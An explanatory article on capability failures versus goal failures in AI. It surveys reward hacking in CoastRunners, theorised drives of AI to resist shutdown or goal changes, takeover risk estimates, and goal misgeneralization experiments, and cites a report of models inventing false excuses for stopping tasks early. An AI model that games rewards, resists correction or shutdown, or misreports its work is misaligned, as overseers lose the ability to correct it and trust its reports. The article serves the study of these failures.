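# Incompetent AI failures versus competent pursuit of the wrong goal

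## The two kinds of failure and the arguments built on them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm in two ways. In a capability failure, it lacks the skill or knowledge to achieve its intended goal, meaning whatever its developers or users wanted it to do. In a goal failure, it skillfully pursues a different goal that nobody intended. Researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe have mostly had goal failures in mind, while many critics of existing AI products point to capability failures.

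An arithmetic mistake is a plain case of missing skill. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to add 4,817 and 2,596, and it answers 7,313. The correct total is 7,413, so the chatbot dropped a carried digit. The wrong total is useless to the user and serves no other purpose. A chatbot with better arithmetic would have given the user exactly what they wanted.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a goal failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. An AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) that learned to play the game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three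 targets again and again, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent beat people on the only measure it had received, but it was useless as a racer. More skill would not have helped, because a better pilot would only have circled more efficiently. So one rough way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether the same system would come closer to what people wanted if it were more skilful but otherwise unchanged.

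### How a system comes to have a wrong goal

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used for the boat, that measure is a reward, a number the system receives for its actions. Actions that brought more reward become more likely on later attempts. Developers first train chatbots to predict the next fragment of a text, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's ratings of answers.

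A system can learn a wrong goal from a flawed specification. The designers choose a measure that differs from what they want, and the system learns to score well on it in a way they did not foresee, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. OpenAI had assumed that the CoastRunners score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, traced the problem to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which strategy is best, unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a fixed value and the reward for a move is the change in that value. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that circles back to its starting point then gets no total reward from shaping, because the gains and losses cancel, whereas the targets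 in CoastRunners gave new rewards on every lap.

The same thing has happened outside games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a health care screening system, in use in 2019, that was trained to predict the cost of patients' care. Black patients had poorer access to care and less money was spent on treating them, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. Even a system that predicted costs very well could make this error.

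In the other route, the reward is correct in every training situation, but an unintended goal can earn exactly the same reward as the intended one, so nothing in the training favours the intended goal. The difference appears only under distribution shift, when the system meets situations unlike those it was trained on. If it then skilfully pursues the unintended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's post describes a hypothetical close to this, in which an agent learns from many racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences and applies that lesson in a setting where the consequences are serious. Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming to be stronger. It was well established by 2023, with more than 70 examples in one database, whereas the examples of goal misgeneralization came from demonstrations and were open to interpretation.

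Language models make it harder to tell missing skill from a wrong goal. A model trained to predict text accurately may produce a falsehood because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because the falsehood is the kind of thing people write. In the second case, the model has done what its training rewarded, and the specification was at fault. Hadshar, following a remark by the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, treats the choice between these explanations as a matter of judgment. Even the botched sum could have the second cause, though missing skill is the simpler explanation.

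### The classical argument

The best-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI is an argument about goal failures. Several authors contributed parts of it, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become very capable, reaching or passing human level at many important tasks.
2. The goals of such systems may differ from the goals their designers intended.
3. For most goals, having more resources and continuing to operate make success more likely.
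4. A sufficiently capable system will recognise this and act accordingly.
5. The harm from a wrong goal therefore grows with the competence of the system pursuing it.

The idea about resources and continued operation comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture in Memphis, uses a chess-playing robot as the example. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programs a survival instinct into it. It likewise has reason to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which are useful for almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the point about switching off in one line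 and adds that a nine-year-old nephew followed it easily, while very smart adults kept disputing it.

Omohundro also argued that capable systems would pursue goals consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for each leg of the journey and end up where it began, with less money. Such circular preferences waste resources by the agent's own standards, and others can exploit them. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to get rid of them until they behaved like the rational agent of economics, which maximises the expected value of a single utility function (a number assigned to each outcome according to how desirable it is). The usual worry about AI depends on this consistency. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes that worry as an unintended goal pursued "with superhuman competence",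 and points out that it assumes a system that remains coherent over a long series of actions. The argument therefore applies poorly to a system that heads in a different direction on every attempt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even one as odd as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is how he answers the objection that a truly intelligent machine would notice that its goal was pointless or wicked. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would accept, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever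 faculty responds to them. Bostrom presents the thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, and expressly not about how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. The thesis removes one reason for confidence that capable systems will have good goals, but it doesn't establish how likely bad ones are.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, extends Omohundro's idea. Some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is staying in existence, at least for goals that extend some way into the future. Another is keeping one's present goals, since an agent is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Developers can correct an arithmetical error like the wrong sum without resistance, but if Bostrom is right, a capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to stop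 them from changing that goal. Bostrom adds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons, and the argument that greater competence means greater danger depends on this claim.

Mathematicians have since proved versions of the claim about convergence. Hadshar cites a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They showed that for most reward functions the best policy tends to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running and choose freely among *n* others. If each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is given a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so continuing to run is the better choice with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is three quarters when *n* is 3 and 99 percent when *n* is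 99. But developers do not choose a system's goals at random, and training might well favour goals that are compatible with shutdown. The example supports a claim about most possible goals, and extending it to the goals that training produces requires further evidence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that machines may be given the wrong goals mainly because people find it so difficult to state their objectives completely and correctly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) observes that AI has always worked within a "standard model", in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise, and argues that this difficulty makes the model untenable in the real world. In a 2014 reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, Russell had already written that the concern was simply the ability to make high-quality decisions, not machine consciousness.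 In a later talk reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), he held that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly. Russell also objected in *Scientific American* that the proposal to pull the plug treats superintelligent machines as "too stupid to think of that possibility".

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the argument its most quoted formulation in a public question-and-answer session, republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher of AI had written that the media exaggerate the dangers and that the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, as with any complex and poorly understood code. Hawking agreed about the media, but he was worried about software that works rather than software that malfunctions: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of people who build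 a hydroelectric dam and drown the ants in the area to be flooded, though they bear the ants no grudge.

Evidence that harm grows with competence was limited when Hadshar reviewed it in 2023. She cites experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately gave agents a flawed reward, and the more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal. In some cases the divergence began abruptly, which would make it hard to anticipate. But Hadshar knew of no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world, and she called the case for existential risk concerning but inconclusive.

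Some researchers now speak much less cautiously. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). "Takeover" here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that anyone wishing to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

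These figures are one expert's judgment, and there is no accepted way to check them. The reasoning behind them is easier to examine, and it applies the classical argument to present-day training. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, told the audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to Field, both speakers regard human feedback as a stopgap because it rewards a system for giving answers that people rate highly, not for helping them. This is the same problem as in CoastRunners, except that the reward is approval instead of points.

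### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, have for years collected questions that language models get wrong, many of them easy for a person, as evidence that the systems are unreliable. In March 2023, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that even weak systems are already dangerous when they have wide access to computer systems, data, money or people they can affect.

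It is unclear whether such errors count for or against the classical argument at all. A chatbot's wrong sum might be evidence that very capable systems are still far off, or that AI behaves too erratically to pursue any goal for long. It might also have no bearing on what a stronger system would pursue, just as poor steering would have done little to explain why the boat was in the lagoon. A separate question is whether unreliable systems with enough access are a larger danger than competent ones pursuing the wrong goal.

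## Trying to do the right thing and being able to do it

Paul Christiano's definition of alignment separates what an AI system is trying to do from whether it succeeds. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), he calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this "intent alignment" because other researchers use "alignment" for a much wider set of problems. On this definition, a chatbot that is trying to help but forgets to carry a digit when adding is still aligned. The CoastRunners boat was not aligned, because it was trying to hit targets when OpenAI wanted it to race.

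Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect because they know too little about the world, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because his definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make them a better assistant but would not make them more aligned.

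Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to buy something H doesn't want, so A seems to fail the definition. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading, on which A meets the definition only if H wants the actual thing A is after. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, on which A's aim is "whatever H wants" and A is merely mistaken about what that is. A can also misjudge whether to ask H. An aligned assistant weighs how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, but it may still ask too often or too rarely.

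Christiano adds that an aligned AI can still make mistakes, including moral and psychological errors. He also says that at very low levels of capability, where an assistant can't recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned.

### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed in a comment on the post that the definition splits building useful AI into two jobs. Developers have to make a system that tries to do what people want, and make it competent enough to succeed. Shah contrasted this with an older division of the work, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then get a machine to produce it.

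Under the older division, if the definition is even slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser will push towards cases where the definition differs from what people really want. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Shah expected the split between motivation and competence to fail less severely. Incompetence would probably lead to small problems, and a system whose motives were nearly right might still accept correction and improve. He also thought people already show that good motivation is possible, since it is easy to imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, but hard to imagine one who could work out the best possible action for any goal somebody else might have.

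Shah called motivation the urgent half because he thought the mistakes of an AI that is trying to do what people want are much less likely to end in human extinction than bad motivation is. More competence does not fix bad motivation. The newsletter essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that has learned to shoot people wearing hats. If its aim improves, it will only hit more of them. Shah admitted that his split was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

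*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence, keeps this division. It treats misalignment and mistakes as separate sources of severe harm, alongside misuse and structural risks. A misaligned system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, while mistakes are unintentional. The technical proposals address misuse and misalignment. This definition of misalignment is narrower than Christiano's because it requires the system to act knowingly. The boat did not know what OpenAI intended, so it could not knowingly act against that intent.

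### Harm done while trying to help

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, found the distinction useful but did not accept that all the urgent problems are problems of motivation. Dai's main example was an AI that damages human values while trying to help. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are more robust. A helpful AI might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral thinking can't keep up. It might invent entertainments far more addictive than existing video games and social media. It might answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case the AI is trying to help, but its users may end up with values they would once have rejected.

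Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realise that its users don't fully understand their own values, help them work these out, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai objected that nobody can say which actions are high-impact without knowing what matters. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might conclude that every available resource should go into stopping space colonisation, and would then regard any other use as an irreversible loss.

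Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about keeping options open, thought a system could behave cautiously without knowing anyone's values. It would avoid actions that greatly change how well it could achieve other goals, even goals picked at random. Turner had experimental results supporting this, which were unpublished at the time. The proposal answers Dai's point about the meaning of "impact", but it helps less with the example of the persuasive argument, because changing a user's mind in conversation may barely alter what the AI could go on to achieve.

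Christiano defended his priorities with rough numbers. He gave a chance of more than one in three that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time, and guessed that in those cases misalignment would destroy about 20 percent of the value of the future. That implies an expected loss of roughly 7 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year over the 20 years. He thought work on how human values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought corrupted values and bad motives posed comparable risks, and put both above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived on that schedule. Neither had a way to derive these figures that the other had to accept.

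Dai and Christiano were closer on what to do. Dai estimated that about 20 people were then working full-time on motivation, and he knew of nobody working on the corruption of values. Even if motivation were ten times as large a risk, he argued, it would be worth moving two people across. Christiano was happy with roughly that ratio. He also regretted having written that the problems outside his definition of alignment were much less urgent, because he thought it wrong to settle research priorities by choosing a definition. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he described a danger close to Dai's that intent alignment doesn't cover. If machines do much of the thinking, people's ideas about how to live may change in ways they would now regret. By then they would be content with the result, and nobody unaffected would be left to notice the mistake.

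Shah and Dai did not settle whose job it is to prevent this. Shah thought that an aligned AI would help operators who cared about protecting their values, and that if operators did not care, the remedy was mostly persuasion and rules. Dai asked why people who could be trusted to coordinate on such rules couldn't also be trusted to delay AI until researchers had solved the problem of motivation. Shah answered that societies find it easier to bind themselves in advance than to stop something already under way. Dai pointed out that AI was once a future technology too, and that nobody bound themselves then. Dai's objection weakens the inference that a failure of competence will be small, but it does not weaken the distinction between motivation and competence.

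### Catastrophic plans made in good faith

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, gave another argument against the same inference. An incompetent mistake need not be clumsy, because a system can be very good at planning but badly wrong about one fact. Kosoy argued that such a system could, with the best intentions, carry out a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user.

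In her exotic example, a system called Alpha is trying to help its user. Elsewhere, a hostile superintelligence called Beta runs simulations of worlds that look just like Alpha's. If Alpha concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations, Beta can influence it by making some irreversible action appear to be what the simulated user wants. Alpha then takes that action in the real world.

Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but thought it would be surprising, especially if developers were training their systems to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction. Shah argued that if Alpha could predict that the user would forbid the action and went ahead anyway, it could hardly be called aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict that the user would give permission, because the user would do so in the simulated world Alpha believes in. The real user might also give permission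 after being manipulated. She added that if safety also requires corrigibility, then good intentions are not sufficient.

Shah's last argument was that he had seen no reason to think disasters of this kind were more probable than disasters caused by an AI pursuing something people do not want. He also preferred a partial solution that researchers could reach. In his analogy, someone has to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin produced more heads than tails. Machine A is easy to build and reports every toss, with a 1 percent chance of error on each. Machine B makes no errors but has only a 50 percent chance of being finished in time. Machine A gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time, while relying on machine B gives it 75 percent of the time, counting a blind guess when the machine isn't ready.

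Shah did not mean this as a proper model of the problem, and it assumes much of what Kosoy disputes. A single misreported toss rarely changes which side has the majority, but in Kosoy's example a single false belief is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Kosoy also doubted that the definition has a clear meaning. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. If the system's assumptions about human behaviour are inadequate, it may infer an entirely wrong reward. An observer could say that the system is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is, or that it is optimising something unrelated to the user's wishes. Kosoy could find no line between these descriptions, and concluded that intent alignment depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret an algorithm. Shah thought the system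 was not aligned, though he granted that the case was fuzzy. He said that the answer would usually be fairly clear with full information, and that interpreting what an algorithm is doing can provide good evidence of safety without proving it.

Kosoy proposed writing down assumptions about the world and showing mathematically that, if they hold, a system will do almost as well as possible by its user's own standards. Shah objected that the guarantee would depend entirely on the assumptions. An engineer who had never thought of resonance, the build-up of vibration that has brought down bridges, could prove a bridge safe against wind and traffic, and it could still collapse. Kosoy answered that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a sound model can cover failures its author never thought of.

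This part of the dispute is still open. Neither of them gave a rule for how wrong a system can be about its user before "mistaken" is no longer the right word, and neither could say how often a capable system would make a disastrous mistake in good faith.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a flight to San Jose, meaning the city in California, and the assistant misreads the request and books one to the capital of Costa Rica. This is a capability failure by the rough test of whether more skill would have helped. The assistant lacked only knowledge, and a more perceptive one would have noticed the Californian address in the user's calendar or asked which city the user meant. It would not be a capability failure if the assistant had known which city the user meant and booked the other to earn a commission.

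In a concrete version of Kosoy's harder example, a shopping system is built on the assumption that people always choose what they most want. Its user is trying to quit smoking but keeps relapsing, so the system infers a strong desire for cigarettes and keeps the house stocked with them. This is a goal failure because greater skill would make the result worse. A more skilled system would be more confident in its false conclusion and would find cheaper cigarettes.

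Suppose instead that the system treats its assumption as a guess that evidence can overturn. When the user complains, it revises its picture of how people behave and stops buying cigarettes. In that case it was only mistaken, and the failure was one of capability. So there is a rough distinction between errors a system can correct from evidence and errors built into how it interprets evidence. If the false assumption were fixed, the system would use it to interpret even the user's complaints. This distinction only partly answers Kosoy, since a real system might revise its assumptions in some circumstances and keep them in others.

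Christiano himself raised the case of a well-meaning AI that builds a badly aligned successor, and he counts the builder as aligned. The builder's mistake is a capability failure, because it wanted a helpful successor but did not know how to make one. The successor's conduct is a goal failure. Shah mentioned this case as the way an AI with good motives could still cause human extinction. Since the damage comes from a competent system with the wrong goal, the case adds a route to the disaster that the classical argument describes.

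Dai pressed Shah and Christiano on a similar case, in which a faithful imitation of a well-meaning human carelessly asks a superintelligent question-answering machine a question that sets the machine working towards a harmful end. Shah at first called this a failure of competence. Dai pointed out that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted, and Shah agreed that if one insisted on treating the imitation and the machine as a single agent, that agent failed on motivation. Christiano thought the pair was not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Dai then asked when, on that view, anyone could call a system aligned without adding "in this situation".

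The difficulty shrinks once one specifies which system failed, but the labels can still mislead people about responsibility. Like the well-meaning builder, human developers who sincerely try to build a helpful AI and produce a harmful one have made a mistake of competence, but that doesn't make the AI's goal any less wrong.

At the other extreme are systems too simple to try to do anything. If a program that reads handwritten digits mistakes a 7 for a 1, it would be odd to ask whether it was trying to help. The mistake is still a capability failure, because a system can lack the skill for a task without having any motives. Such a program can also have a goal failure, which more skill would not fix. The health care system that rated patients by the cost of their treatment also had no motives, but its designers gave it the wrong target. This sense of "goal failure" is broader than Christiano's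 definition, which applies only to systems that can sensibly be described as trying. Shah wrote during the discussion that probably every deep-learning system of the time was too weak to be described that way.

### What "trying" can mean without a mind

Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words such as "motive" apply to an AI system. He rejects the shortcut of saying that a system is trying to get whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that a person is trying to maximise the number of their descendants. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* warns that the related word "goal-directed" covers several different concepts. Commercial pressure might well favour systems that are goal-directed in one sense, such as finishing the tasks people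 give them, but these systems wouldn't necessarily have the zealous drive to control everything that the most alarming arguments require.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of attributing goals that makes no assumption about consciousness. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats something as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. An opponent can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, though nobody could do so by tracing the current through its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, whatever its internal workings.

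One objection is that this makes it too easy to have a goal. Dennett's example was a lectern, which could be described as wanting to stay where it is. But that description predicts nothing new about the lectern, so there is no point in adopting it. With the chess computer, the stance gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by other means.

On a more demanding view, a system is trying to bring about an outcome if some part of it represents that outcome and uses the representation to select actions. Programmers of a traditional chess engine write a function that scores positions, so anyone who reads the code can find what the engine is trying to achieve. A thermostat also meets the condition in a minimal way, because its dial setting represents a temperature and controls the heating, which is a reason to treat "trying" as a matter of degree. Trained neural networks are harder to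 interpret because nobody wrote the goal in. Researchers have to search for it among a very large number of learned values, and they may find that no single part of the network both represents an outcome and uses that representation to select actions.

These accounts can conflict when applied to the same machine. Suppose the CoastRunners boat had learned only a sequence of steering movements that happened to hit the targets. On its training course, an observer could predict its behaviour well by assuming it wanted points, even though nothing inside it represented points or targets. If someone then moved the targets elsewhere in the lagoon, this boat would keep circling through empty water, whereas a boat that was tracking the targets would follow them. Attributing a goal is therefore most useful when it predicts behaviour in situations new to the system, and researchers have built formal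 tests for attributing goals around ideas like this.

Predictions from a goal also depend on what we assume the system believes. An assistant that goes to buy apples could want to please H and think H likes apples, or it could equally just want apples. Telling it that H prefers oranges should show which goal it has, provided it has no reason to hide that goal.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an assessment from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research based mainly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that invent nonsensical excuses for stopping a task before it is complete. It is hard to tell whether a model believes such an excuse. If it does, it has misjudged the task and better judgment would help, but if it doesn't, it is knowingly giving its user less than they asked for.

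## Wrong goals learned in training: definitions and experiments

By 2019 a few researchers had explicitly separated failures of skill from failures of goal in trained systems, but the first demonstrations came in two 2022 papers. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games and then altered the games. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that covers any learning system and added more examples. Rohin Shah, who had defended the split between motivation and competence in the discussion of Christiano's post, also supplied the name "goal misgeneralization" for what Langosco's group had been calling "objective robustness failure".

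Both papers study cases where the reward is correct throughout training, unlike the reward in CoastRunners. A system with a misgeneralized goal earns little of that reward in the new setting.

### Agents and devices

A low score in a new setting could mean that the system has lost its skill or that it is skilfully doing something else. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches what a system does and compares the explanation that it is an "agent", which picks moves because they serve some goal, with the explanation that it is a "device", which follows a rule linking what it perceives to what it does.

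The test has four steps:

1. The observer lists the goals the system might have and gives each a weight, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. The weights add up to 1.
2. For each goal, the observer works out how probable the observed moves would be if the system were pursuing it, multiplies by the goal's weight, and adds up the results. The total is the probability of the moves under the "agent mixture".
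3. The observer does the same for a list of devices, which gives the probability under the "device mixture".
4. The observer compares the two totals.

In symbols, with τ for the observed sequence of moves, *R* for a goal, *d* for a device and *w* for a weight:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *w*(*R*) × *p*(τ | *R*)

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *p*(τ | *d*)

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new setting and the agent mixture, on average, gives the system's runs there a higher probability than the device mixture does. If the reward is low and the device mixture gives the higher probability, the system has lost its capabilities. The same calculation also shows which goal best explains the behaviour.

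Suppose a system on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and an observer sees it move right ten times. The observer considers four goals, each a distant square in one of the four directions, gives each a weight of one quarter, and assumes that agents never make mistakes. The ten moves are certain if the goal is the square on the right and impossible if it is any of the others, so the agent mixture is 1/4. If the observer models a device as moving at random, the device mixture is (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million, which makes the moves roughly 260,000 times as likely under the agent explanation. If the reward was on a square above the starting point, the observer would conclude that the system had pursued the wrong goal.

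But "always go right" is also a device, and it makes the ten moves just as certain as the right-hand goal does. If the observer's devices are four fixed rules, one for each direction and equally weighted, the device mixture also gives the moves a probability of 1/4, and the test favours neither agents nor devices. An observer who puts half the weight on "always go right" will favour devices by two to one. One who gives that rule a weight of one in a thousand, and the rest to random movement, will favour agents by about 250 to one. The ten moves are the same in all these cases, so the differences in the result come entirely from what the observer believed beforehand.

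Orseau and colleagues considered every rule that reacts to the last move and to whatever lies directly ahead, and treated all these rules alike instead of choosing a few devices by hand. In effect, the device mixture starts by giving each move a probability of one quarter, and a move's probability rises each time it recurs in the same situation. If our system was already facing right and crossed only empty squares, the probability of its ten moves is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which comes to 1/286. They also let agents make mistakes, with every error rate equally likely, which lowers the probability of ten correct moves towards the right-hand goal from 1 to 1/11. With four goals, the agent mixture then gives the moves a probability of about 1/44, so the odds favour an agent by 6.5 to 1. But if the observer had listed 26 goals, with only one to the right, the odds would be even,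 and with 100 goals, again with only one to the right, they would favour a device by almost four to one.

A different kind of test, such as putting a wall in the system's path, would help more than collecting more of the same evidence. If the system went around the wall and continued to the right, few simple rules would predict the detour. In one trial by Orseau and colleagues, a figure took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The observer still classified it as an agent because the route was hard to explain otherwise. It classified a figure that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, by a margin of more than 200 million to one. The observer considered only the goals of reaching one of four balloons, so a system that circled to collect points, as the boat did, could also have been classified as a device.

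The test is relative to an observer by design. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that its inventors tried it only in small gridworlds, which are simple simulated floors of square cells. Langosco and colleagues also checked it in a 20-by-20 gridworld, using several kinds of scripted behaviour. The test gave a 99.99 percent probability that a figure was an agent when it took the shortest path to the goal's former location, and about 7 percent when it wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route. These results show that the test works on cases the researchers had scripted to be clear.

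They acknowledged that for anything as complex as a video game, a sensible list of goals is hard to write and the calculation quickly becomes impossible. They classified their trained agents by watching how the agents behaved. The other half of the definition is also loose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition never formally specifies how low a "low" reward has to be.

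### Coins, mazes and keys

In CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach, the agents still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

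The researchers counted two outcomes separately. If the agent died or got stuck on an ordinary level, they recorded a capability failure. If it missed a relocated coin but reached the end of the level, they recorded goal misgeneralization. Because an agent may bump into a coin by accident, they also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would collect it. Their agents collected it slightly more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

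Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and those agents then went for coins wherever they were. So a small amount of informative training can correct a wrong goal that persists through a very large amount of uninformative training. But the designers have to know which feature to vary, and in these experiments they knew because they had built the flaw themselves.

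Even in a game this simple, it takes extra work to identify the wrong goal. The agent's goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far. But the network also has a "critic", which estimates during training how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part of the network that chose the moves.

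Two experiments used mazes. In one, a mouse learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Training with the cheese placed randomly in a small region around the corner helped only partly, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The other maze experiment tested whether the agent followed colour or shape. During training the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so the agent could not learn to find it by location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there. It had learned to follow colour more than shape. Training did not distinguish the goal of reaching the line from the goal of reaching the yellow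 object, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which goal the designers wanted.

An agent can learn a wrong goal even if that goal does not perfectly match the intended one in training, as the game of keys and chests shows. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys and opening chests along the way worked well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

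*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests a training method intended to prevent such failures, offers a practical substitute for the agents-and-devices calculation. It measures how well a system performs on levels where the intended goal and the suspected wrong goal call for the same behaviour, and how well it achieves the wrong goal on levels where the two conflict. If a system does well on both measures but earns little of the intended reward where the goals conflict, incapacity is a poor explanation. In the study's version of keys and chests, at most three chests were reachable on the conflicting levels, so an agent carrying more than three keys probably valued keys too highly. This test needs only a guess at the wrong goal, not weights for every possible goal and device, but a bad guess could make a purposeful system look incompetent.

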